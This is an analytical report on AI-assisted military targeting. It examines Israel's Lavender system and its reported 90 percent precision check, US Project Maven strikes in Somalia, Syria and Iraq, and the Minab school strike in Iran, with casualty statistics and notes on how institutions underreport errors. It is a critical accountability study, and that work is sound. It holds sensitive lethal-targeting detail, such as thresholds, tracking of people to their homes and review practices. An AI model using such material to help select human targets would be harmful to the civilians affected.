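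A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the team also used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when training the software. Its list of known militants included civil defence workers, who are rescue staff, and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained this way flags people whose phone records resemble a rescue worker's. Officers said that Lavender flagged police and civil defence workers by mistake, along with militants' relatives and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

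Officers set the score above which a person became a target, and they changed it during the campaign. B., a senior officer, said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when there weren't enough "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, about 1.6 percent of the population. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list came to include many police and civil defence staff, and B. thought it "a shame to waste bombs" on them. The cut-off therefore depended partly on how many bombs the air force was ready to drop, so no single error rate can describe the whole campaign.

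The journalist Spencer Ackerman called Lavender "an AI for Signature Strikes" in Forever Wars' *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence*. That description fits how the software chose people, but the army then tracked each man by name to his home, as in a personality strike. An auditor would have to check both whether the named man was in the house and whether he was a fighter.

### The check that found 90 percent

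For about the first two weeks of the war, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and concluded that it was 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The officers told Abraham that the army gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists on the basis of this check.

Because the staff sampled only people whom Lavender had already flagged, the figure is an estimate of precision, not a false positive rate. A 10 percent false positive rate would mean that Lavender had flagged about 225,000 people who weren't militants, six times the list's reported peak size. The check also couldn't show how many militants Lavender missed.

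If the 90 percent held for the longest list, then:

people wrongly marked = 10% × 37,000 = 3,700

The sample was large enough to estimate precision. If the staff checked 300 people and confirmed 270, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for precision runs from about 86 to 93 percent, which corresponds to between 2,600 and 5,100 of the 37,000 people being wrongly marked. The 37,000 were nominated as targets, and the officers didn't say how many the air force attacked, though B. spoke of "thousands".

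A precision of 90 percent is plausible for Lavender. A classified army list that leaked in 2025 names 47,653 members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, or about 2 percent of Gaza's population. If 33,300 of Lavender's 37,000 names were right, it had found about 70 percent of the listed members and wrongly flagged 0.16 percent of everyone else. SKYNET's reported false positive rate was similar before its analysts added training data, but a far smaller share of its flags can have been right, because couriers were much rarer in Pakistan than militants were in Gaza.

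There are better reasons to doubt the figure. According to Ynet, the intelligence unit itself sampled the predictions and reached the conclusion, so the check was not independent. Neither account describes the evidence the staff used, but they probably read the intelligence file on each person. If the file consisted largely of the calls and contacts that had produced the high score, the staff would tend to agree with the software whether or not it was right.

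It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. The check concerned "affiliation with Hamas", but B. took the other 10 percent to be people who weren't in the military wing at all. Hamas also governed Gaza, so many of the people affiliated with it were clerks, police officers and rescue workers. Suppose the staff confirmed 90 of every 100 people, and 15 of those 90 worked for the government and had no military role:

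precision for the military wing = (90 − 15) ÷ 100 = 75%

people wrongly marked = 25% × 37,000 = 9,250

Anyone who used the same loose definition to label the training data and to check the results would still have reported 90 percent accuracy, because the test labels would have been contaminated too.

The check also happened at one time and presumably at one threshold. Suppose the list had 20,000 names then, and lowering the threshold later added 17,000 people, of whom only 60 percent were militants. The list would wrongly mark 2,000 + 6,800 = 8,800 people, and its precision would fall from 90 to 76 percent. The officers mentioned no second check after the threshold changed.

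The 90 percent figure doesn't include mistakes made later in the process. To attack people at home, the army used tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, which alerted officers when a marked person's phone entered the family house. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". A check of the militant's name against his file could confirm him as a correct target even though the bomb would hit whoever had the phone.

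The army sometimes bombed a house when the marked man wasn't there, because officers hadn't verified his location in real time. If, hypothetically, 90 percent of the marked men were militants and 80 percent of those militants were at home when the bomb fell, 72 percent of strikes would have hit a marked militant.

### Twenty-second reviews and the army's reply

Human reviewers might have caught some of these mistakes. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, reviewed dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". According to the officers, reviewers only had to check that a supposed junior militant was male, which they could do by listening to his voice. The armed groups' military wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably an error, but this check would not catch men who had been wrongly marked.

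Kahn and colleagues, who tested the West Point cadets, doubt the early reports of 20-second reviews, and that figure does seem to come from B. alone. The review was also only one stage, since approval still depended on an estimate of how many civilians would die. But two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so this second stage would have stopped few strikes. Abraham also reported that the automated software used for these estimates miscalculated how many civilians were in each house.

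In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found operational data that the army had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm what the army had used the data for, but it resembled press descriptions of a system that tracked evacuation by mobile phone. In a territory with little electricity and damaged phone masts, a block with few active phones could still be full of people.

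The army denied nearly all of this. It told Abraham that its software consisted of "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", and that an analyst had to examine every target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes an army statement describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan argue that such tools are only a "very preliminary" step, after which legal advisers and senior intelligence officers review the recommendations in a "target room".

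Some of this fits what the officers said. A database can contain a score, and software that is wrong one time in ten would produce a list of unconfirmed names. One officer who defended Lavender said senior commanders were worth an analyst's time, so the "target room" may describe how the army handled them. But "database" is a poor description of a tool that learns from examples and ranks people, and Unit 8200's data science chief said in a private lecture in 2023 that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold.

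The two sides give contradictory accounts of how carefully analysts checked the names of junior militants. Staff capacity doesn't rule out either account. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working eight-hour days would need 46 days, which is slow but possible for an army that wanted new targets every morning. A log of how many names the analysts rejected, and why, would largely settle the matter. If they examined every name carefully and one in ten was wrong, they should have rejected thousands.

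### Named fighters among the dead

In August 2025 the same two outlets, this time with The Guardian, published totals from a classified database kept by Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that it listed 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, on the basis of documents captured from the groups. As of May 2025 it recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 together. A specific piece of intelligence supported each certain death. Gaza's Health Ministry then put the total number of dead at 53,000:

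civilian share = 1 − 8,900 ÷ 53,000 ≈ 83%

If only the certain deaths are counted, the share is 86 percent. The army confirmed that the database exists. In its first statement, in July, it didn't dispute the numbers, but three weeks later it asked to "rephrase" its reply and called the numbers incorrect, without explaining why.

The calculation counts everyone not on the list as a civilian, the reverse of counting every military-age man as an enemy. Mohr (2025), in *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data*, sets out five objections by Salo Aizenberg of HonestReporting, a group that criticises coverage of Israel. Four are that the list leaves out unidentified fighters, men who joined during the war, smaller armed groups and Hamas's political leaders. The fifth is that the ministry's total includes natural deaths and people killed by Hamas.

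The unidentified fighters and new recruits are the most serious omissions, and +972 Magazine's own sources agreed that the true number of dead militants was probably higher. American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 people during the war, and many of them wouldn't appear in older documents. The objection about political leaders is weaker, because a mayor who belongs to Hamas is a civilian under the Red Cross's test.

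The total may be too low as well, as The Forward's *There’s a shocking new report on civilian deaths in Gaza* points out while rejecting the headline. A later study in The Lancet estimated more than 75,000 violent deaths in the first 16 months of the war alone, according to Common Dreams' *Lancet Study Shows 75,000+ 'Killed Violently' in First 16 Months* (2026). That estimate covers only violent deaths, so it also answers most of the objection about natural ones. The civilian share depends heavily on which figures one combines:

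| Fighters killed | Total killed | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 8,900 (named in the database) | 53,000 (ministry, May 2025) | 83% |
| 8,900 | 75,000 (study's estimate for January 2025) | 88% |
| 20,000 (army chief's claim, January 2025) | 53,000 | 62% |
| 20,000 | 75,000 | 73% |

So "at least 83%" is too strong, since the two known gaps push the share in opposite directions. The true ratio could be two civilians for every fighter, as an army spokesman claimed in 2023, but only if the database is missing about 8,800 dead fighters, nearly as many as it contains.

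But the army's higher counts also have problems. It reported 13,000 militants killed in February 2024 and 12,000 a week later, then 17,000 that August and 14,000 two months after that. These are cumulative totals, which can fall only if someone corrects them. A security source told +972 Magazine that the early figures were estimates that relied largely on officers' reports from the field. A battalion in Rafah killed about 100 people and recorded them all as terrorists, though an officer there testified that all but two had been unarmed. Haaretz, an Israeli newspaper, found that of 200 "terrorists" whom a division had reportedly killed in central Gaza, only 10 could be verified as Hamas members.

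All Israel News' *Guardian '83%' civilian death toll claim is farcical* quotes a better method proposed by Andrew Fox of the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank. He says researchers should first publish their definition of a combatant, then combine named lists with obituaries, prisoner interrogations and units' after-action reports, and let others repeat the work. This is sensible, except that the Rafah officer contradicted the after-action reports.

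The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) separately estimates that civilians were 94 percent of those killed in about the first six months after Israel resumed its offensive in March 2025. The estimate is based on data from ACLED, an independent group that tracks political violence.

None of these shares is an error rate for Lavender or the Gospel. They include deaths in ground fighting and civilians killed beside correctly identified targets. One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten other people. If the army bombed 1,000 such houses and every target was a militant, 91 percent of the dead would be civilians. If only 900 were militants, the share would be 92 percent. When an army accepts that many deaths around each target, the civilian share hardly changes with the accuracy of the software.

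### The army's later figures

In January 2026 senior military officials told Israeli reporters that the army accepted a toll of around 70,000, close to the Gaza health ministry's count of 71,667, after earlier casting doubt on the ministry's numbers (Reuters, 2026). The figure was not a formal finding, and a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, said the reports "do not reflect official data", according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*. Officials were still working out how many of the dead were combatants, but estimated about 25,000, according to All Israel News' *Gaza death toll*. That would make 65 percent of the dead civilians, or nearly two for each fighter.

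The ministry's toll passed 73,000 in June 2026 (Shurafa and Magdy, 2026, *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000*). In July, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* put the number of fighters killed since the October 2025 ceasefire at about 420, at least half of everyone killed in that time. That implies a far lower civilian share than for the war as a whole, but the figure relies on the army's classification of the dead, which is disputed.

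### How far the officers' accounts can be trusted

Most of the many outlets that repeated the Lavender story were retelling what the same six officers had told one journalist, so their reports add little evidence. Four of the six gave the figure of 37,000, and two described the limit of 15 or 20 civilians.

The better support comes from material the army produced for other purposes, such as its web pages on the Gospel, Sariel's book and the data science chief's slides. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the army uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, though it couldn't establish when or where the army had used any of these systems. Together, these sources are good evidence that the tools exist and of roughly how they work, but weaker evidence that every unit used them as carelessly as B. described.

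People who talk to a magazine critical of the war may be unusually troubled by what they saw, but that can't fully explain these accounts, because B. defended the machine, saying he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The officers mostly described the first weeks of the war, and A. said the army later lowered the number of civilian deaths it would accept. They can reliably report what their superiors told them to check, but not how often the men they approved were civilians, since they moved on to the next name and seldom learned who had died.

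The army could measure Lavender's precision by counting how many of the people the software marked in late 2023 appear in the membership documents the army captured. The documents don't depend on phone records, so this would give a much better estimate than the original check, as long as the developers hadn't used the same documents to train the software. Recruits who joined too late to be listed would make the estimate somewhat too low. The journalists can't do the comparison because they obtained the database's totals without the names.

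## AI-assisted strikes by the United States in Somalia, Iraq, Syria and Iran

The Defense Department has not published an accuracy check on Maven's use in combat, and nobody has leaked one like the check on Lavender. Outsiders have had to infer what the software did from casualty records, official remarks and a few strikes that reporters traced.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's software reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by American special operations forces, in December 2017. For an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published jointly in November 2026, Shabibi compared the strikes that Airwars attributes to the United States in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results:

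| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | just over 1 in 5 |

At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven is meant to find more targets faster, so it could have contributed to the 35 deaths without making targeting less accurate.

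The share of strikes that harmed civilians is closer to a measure of accuracy, though it also includes collateral harm. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and just over one in five of 153 is between 31 and 33. A standard test for the difference between two proportions, using 32, gives:

z = (0.209 − 0.141) ÷ √(0.189 × 0.811 × (1/64 + 1/153)) ≈ 1.2

The z-score is 1.1 or 1.3, depending on whether 31 or 33 strikes were harmful. Statisticians usually look for about 2 before ruling out chance. If the true share had not changed, a gap this large in either direction would still appear about a quarter of the time.

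This result doesn't rule out an effect from Maven. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17, so the data are consistent with a large increase in harm, no change, or a slight improvement. Reliably detecting a rise of this size would take about 480 strikes in each period.

Other things changed at about the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the near-certainty rules there. His administration let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. If Bolduc, the retired general who spoke to Amnesty, was right about how the military treated military-age men there from 2017, that treatment alone could have raised both the number of strikes and the share that killed civilians.

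Maven may also have done very little at first. Manson writes that the first algorithms in Somalia flagged everything and that analysts soon stopped using them, so part of the "after" period may belong with the "before". Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars, but he could have been describing the loose supervision of the whole campaign rather than the software. Shabibi, who concedes that other factors contributed, calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from the cases available.

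The looser rules came months before Maven and covered only part of Somalia, which offers one way to separate their effects. Strikes in the designated area between the rule change and December 2017 took place under the looser rules without Maven, and later strikes elsewhere in the country took place with Maven under tighter rules. Someone could compare these groups now using the dates and approximate places Airwars records, but each group would contain too few strikes to settle much.

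Military records would be far more useful. For each strike, a researcher would need to know whether an analyst had seen a Maven detection before nominating the target, which rules applied, who approved the attack and why any civilians died. The researcher could then compare strikes with and without a detection in the same area and month. The comparison would still be imperfect, because analysts may have used the software mainly for the hardest cases.

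### A vehicle at Barisha

Maven's role in one Syrian strike is clearer, though it took more than six years to become public. In October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near the village of Barisha to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance covered the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press.

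Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), reports that human observers missed the vehicle carrying Barakat and his two friends, but the software detected it and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing the two friends. Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand.

Maven detected a vehicle that was there, so a test of the model would count the detection as a rather impressive success. A person judged, in the middle of a raid, that the people inside were a threat. But nobody would have fired on the vehicle if it had not been detected, so the software was a necessary cause of the deaths even if it made no error. A model that finds things people overlook also creates more decisions about what those things are, and the people making those decisions may know very little.

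The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. If the military had good evidence that the men were fighters, Maven correctly identified a threat to the raiding force. Nobody outside the military can check whether it did. The only detailed public account of what the men were doing is Barakat's, and he describes an ordinary drive home, with pumpkin seeds and coffee bought on the road.

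### "No way of knowing"

On the night of 2 February 2024, after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, said that month that Maven's algorithms helped to identify the targets. Airwars describes this as the first time the US military had publicly said that AI helped to identify targets for individual strikes.

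One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student in Iraq. His brother Anmar said he had been standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit it. The Defense Department later acknowledged one civilian casualty from that night, and the chief of staff of the Air Force signed a letter of condolence to the family, dated 29 January 2025. The letter didn't explain what had happened. Local reports gave a higher toll of up to three civilians killed, as well as up to five medical workers from the Popular Mobilisation Forces, Iraq's Iranian-backed militias.

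When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said the internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among the 85 Moore had described.

Both statements could be true, because an investigation that doesn't look at software will find no indication that it was used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target. Moore's statement is better evidence than the spokesperson's first reply, since she knew the system and was speaking within weeks of the strikes. But she told Bloomberg only that computer vision had helped to show "where there might be threats", which doesn't necessarily mean it flagged every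 target on the list.

Al-Rawi's death also isn't evidence that the software was wrong. The car seems to have been the target, and the military hasn't said what or whom it thought was inside. If the car was a proper target, his death was collateral harm, and a perfect vision model would have led to the same result. To attribute his death to an AI error, an investigator would need to know that software nominated the car and that the nomination was mistaken, and the public record establishes neither.

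Central Command's second reply is a bigger problem for measuring AI's effect than the answer in this one case. If the command can't say which of its strikes relied on AI, it can't compare their results with those of other strikes, and it has no data to support its claims that AI improves accuracy. Shabibi had to compare time periods in Somalia for the same reason.

### The scale of the campaign in Iran

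The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was much larger. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the attack was nearly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

The number of those targets first nominated by software is unknown. According to Klare, senior officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first day. That would be a substantial part of the 1,000, but "generated" could mean that the software found new targets or only produced precise coordinates for places already on a list.

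The White House's accounting of 8 April lists 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The White House called all the targets legitimate, but the New York Times and other outlets documented destroyed civilian facilities. Even if only one target in 100 had been the wrong place, the campaign would have hit 130 wrong places.

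The three listed groups, which make up nearly 40 percent of the total, probably consist largely of fixed sites. Identifying such sites is a different problem from judging people in Somalia. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, said in a Military Times article carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting works in large offensives against targets that aren't camouflaged. A model can easily find a large building, but it may miss that a headquarters has become a school because the roof may look the same.

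### Who died at Minab

Two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. Staff had just learned of the war and were phoning parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026) quotes a Red Crescent doctor who said that the principal and a teacher moved pupils to the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second hit that room.

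The official toll changed many times. State media first reported 5 deaths, and by that evening officials were reporting 108, according to *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026), an early account by the human rights group Hengaw. The figure then rose to 168. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor announced a final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Of the 120 pupils killed, 73 were boys, who studied on the ground floor, although much of the coverage described a girls' school.

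Airwars doesn't include a government's list of the dead in its minimum death toll without independent sources, so its researchers traced the victims through interviews with relatives, local news and social media, and reconstructed family trees to link siblings and parents. They could confirm 152 deaths at first, and by 8 October 2026 their minimum had risen to 157, all identified by name. Of these, 123 were children aged 13 or younger. At least 95 other people were wounded.

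The evidence for this death toll is unusually good. Much of the early confusion seems to have come from the condition of the bodies. About 40 percent could not be identified at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. The Iranian authorities lowered their own toll as the identifications came in, which they would have had little reason to do if they were inventing deaths for propaganda. Their final count is one below the independent minimum. The American press continued to report higher figures, up to about 180, for months.

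### An old record and a warning from 2019

President Trump first said that Iran had hit the school. But video and missile fragments pointed to a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only American forces used in this war, according to Amnesty International. Amnesty also found that the school had been struck individually, in an attack that hit 12 other structures in the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. Weapon failure is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the use of two precision weapons on the school suggests that planners had given it its own aim point.

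The school was part of that compound in satellite images from 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets for the military, still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command (The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026)). By then the school had a website and was active on social media.

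In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the entry as early as 2019, and says that officials kept revalidating the school as a target. If that is accurate, the entry passed the review meant to catch such errors, perhaps several times. Each approval would have made the target look better supported, although the evidence was the same old record. Analysts who watched Basim Razzo's house in Mosul in 2015 made a similar mistake when they treated uninformative video as confirmation of an outdated report.

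The legal test is what commanders could reasonably have known, and here they could have known quite a lot. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because the school was "clearly identifiable" and the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department called the mission's report not credible. Trump has said that nobody did it on purpose, but that doesn't really answer the mission's finding, which concerns recklessness more than intent.

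### Whether AI was incidental

The dates are the best argument that AI was incidental. If the fence was up by 2016, the database had classed the building with the base since before Project Maven began in 2017, and human analysts maintained the record. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought the missile had simply gone to the coordinates it was given.

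Crootof (2026), a law professor, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the fault lies in the Defense Department's process for selecting targets, whether or not that process includes AI. She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, a war fought mostly before Maven existed. But she also thinks that AI makes bad data more dangerous, because a force can act on it faster, more often and with more confidence.

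In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). These findings should count for more than officials' statements in March, less than two weeks after the strike, because they follow months of inquiry. However, the public has only a second-hand description of them.

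"Overreliance on AI" could also mean several things. A vision model might have misidentified the site as military. A language model might have left the analyst's doubts out of its summary of the file. Or Maven might have displayed the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry as a valid target, and staff might have trusted it without checking how old the entry was. Klare's account, that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, is closest to the last of these.

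In that version, the software did not create the mistake, but it still contributed by displaying it in the same format as a thousand better-founded targets. If Maven's combined display omits each record's date and history, it can hide the information the analyst most needs. Investigators could establish this fairly easily if the system logged what it showed the people who approved the strike.

Outsiders may still disagree about AI's role in a strike after the facts are known. Crootof writes that the crew of the Vincennes, which attacked an Iranian airliner, deferred to a machine that had mislabelled the aircraft, whereas Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected a correct identification.

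### Whether speed removed the checks

The rival view is that the error was old but would have been caught in a slower campaign. Its main support is a CNN report that commanders bypassed warnings about the intelligence. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so out of "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists at the start of the war (Consortium News, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, 2026). Analysts could not update all the records before the attack began. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned more generally that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

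Speed can't explain the whole failure. The entry stayed wrong for about ten years, and for more than six of them after the analyst's warning, when nobody was in a hurry. Nor is it obvious that a last check would have taken too long. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare one target with a recent satellite image and a public map:

1,000 targets × 15 minutes = 250 hours

That is one eight-hour shift for about 31 analysts. Difficult sites would take longer, but the lists existed before the war, so the work could have started before the first day. A commander who skipped it probably saved only hours or days.

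The capacity to strike quickly may still have made the checks seem optional. A force that can hit only 100 targets a day has to choose the best 100, so a building whose status an analyst has questioned is a natural one to drop or postpone, but a force that can hit 1,000 has less reason to drop any. Postponing the strike even until that evening would probably have saved most of the victims, because the school was already sending the children home. This argument applies whether or not AI chose the school. But the Revolutionary Guard compound next door was an obvious target for the first wave, and human planners with a shorter list might well have hit the school at the same hour.

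Cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm are another possible cause. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026), and Politico reported that Central Command's civilian casualty team fell from ten people to one. The cuts left fewer people to object, but the wrong entry had also gone uncorrected during the years when the centre had its full staff.

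On present evidence, the most likely explanation is that reviewers kept approving an old human error and commanders wanted a long list of targets quickly. AI probably mattered most in compiling that list, by making its length possible and perhaps by making its entries look more reliable than they were. The investigation's records could change this explanation, particularly if they show that a model had assessed the building itself.

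### The investigation so far

An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*). One of CNN's sources said that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. Public statements have lagged well behind. On 24 June, Trump said that it might never be known who was at fault (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*).

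The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of the report in April. The report then went back to Central Command, whose strike it examined. In May, Cooper said that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). An official later attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT. That explanation is plausible and fits the history of the database entry, but the delay also let the command control when the public would learn of its mistakes.

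In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders still hadn't ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out these reviews. It once did so without an express request, after American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and its findings undermined Trump's claims about their success. Its director was later fired, according to Egypt Independent, which also carried CNN's reporting. The agency therefore has good reason to wait for an order. Without the review, investigators may be able to say that the record was wrong but not why it wasn't corrected after the 2019 warning.

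In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked what role AI had played in selecting targets (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). That month, the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the aid agency USAID began a wider review of the war (Brest, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*, 2026). In a letter of 24 July, Kaine asked how analysts can formally report doubts about a target and what happens to the target afterwards, and set a deadline of 14 August.

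According to Bloomberg's October report, the investigation had been nearly finished for months, and Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon did not appear to have released it by early December.

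## Incentives that distort reported performance

The people who hold the evidence about targeting errors often have reasons not to examine it closely or publish it, and the Pentagon's handling of the Minab report is one example. A motive for distorting a figure doesn't prove that anyone has distorted it, and most of the practices involved also have an innocent explanation. But nearly all the motives favour recording fewer errors, so any distortions won't cancel out in the totals.

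### Commands that investigate their own strikes

An official count of civilian deaths starts at zero and rises only when a command accepts a report against its own forces. Investigating further takes staff away from the campaign and can only raise the count or leave it unchanged. Commanders have also had considerable discretion over how thoroughly to investigate. War on the Rocks explains that they are not necessarily obliged to investigate accidental civilian casualties unless a war crime is suspected. Outsiders who report a death have to supply the date, the place and some reason to think that American forces were responsible, although the best record of all three is usually the command's own strike log. *Mistakes in War*, a legal study, lists reliance on units to investigate themselves among the flaws in casualty investigations.

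The best evidence that the military's self-reporting misses many civilian casualties comes from its own review. According to TRT World, a 2018 Joint Staff review found that external sources had reported 58 percent of the civilian casualties identified between 2015 and 2017. The military's own reporting therefore accounted for at most 42 percent of the identified casualties, and many others were never identified.

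Researchers at RAND, a think tank that assessed the Pentagon's procedures, compared estimates of civilian deaths in Syria in 2019. Independent counts ranged from 490 to 1,118, while the official figure was 21, or 2 to 4 percent of the independent counts. Michael McNerney of RAND described the Pentagon's approach to outside reports as "defensive" and sceptical, according to Nextgov's *After 20 Years of Civilian Drone Strike Deaths* (2022).

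Low casualty counts may result from disorganisation rather than bad faith. Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022) reports that McNerney also called the department's data management a "hot mess" and said that even the defense secretary's office had trouble getting data. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes commands that kept their records on separate spreadsheets, and a case in which the damage assessment sat on a classified network that the reviewing officials couldn't open. But a missing entry in the strike log usually closes a case, so disorder lowers the count just as self-interest does, and commands therefore have little reason to fix it.

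Commands can also say that they hold the imagery and the logs and have the authority to change tactics, which is a good reason to involve them but not to let them make the final judgment. In May 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Admiral Cooper whether Central Command had checked public claims that almost 40 strikes had hit Iranian schools and hospitals. He said it hadn't. Five days later he told a House committee that he had spent the weekend assessing the claims with his team and that only the Minab strike matched an American one, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* (2026).

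He may be right about many of them, because Israel was also bombing Iran. In two days, a team can check 40 reports against a strike log, but it can't interview witnesses. The officer doing the checking was also in charge of the strikes.

The problem exists in Britain as well as the United States. A tribunal case decided in 2025 revealed that a British minister can reject an allegation of civilian harm before the government publishes it (Airwars, *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments*, 2026). Airwars rates Britain below the United States and says that, of the three countries it compares, only the Netherlands has made tangible progress.

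### Speed as the measure of success

Maven's developers worked towards speed from early on. According to CSET, General Erik Kurilla, who championed the system at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, judged their progress by "the efficiency of targeting" rather than by whether they had finished specific software. This was a sensible way to manage programmers because they could change direction whenever something didn't work. It also led to the comparison between a cell of about 20 people and the 2,000 staff of 2003, which measures labour saved.

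Army leaders then set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. CSET's description of the goal includes decisions to dismiss a target, so it doesn't mean 1,000 strikes. The headline of Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* kept the number and lost the word "quality", which had no number attached to it. If all 20 people in the cell did nothing but decide, the goal would allow each of them 72 seconds per decision:

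20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds

Judging a targeting cell by volume can hide a large increase in mistakes. Suppose a slow cell nominates 100 targets a day and 95 percent are correct, while a fast one nominates 1,000 and 85 percent are correct:

| | Nominated | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cell | 100 | 95 | 5 |
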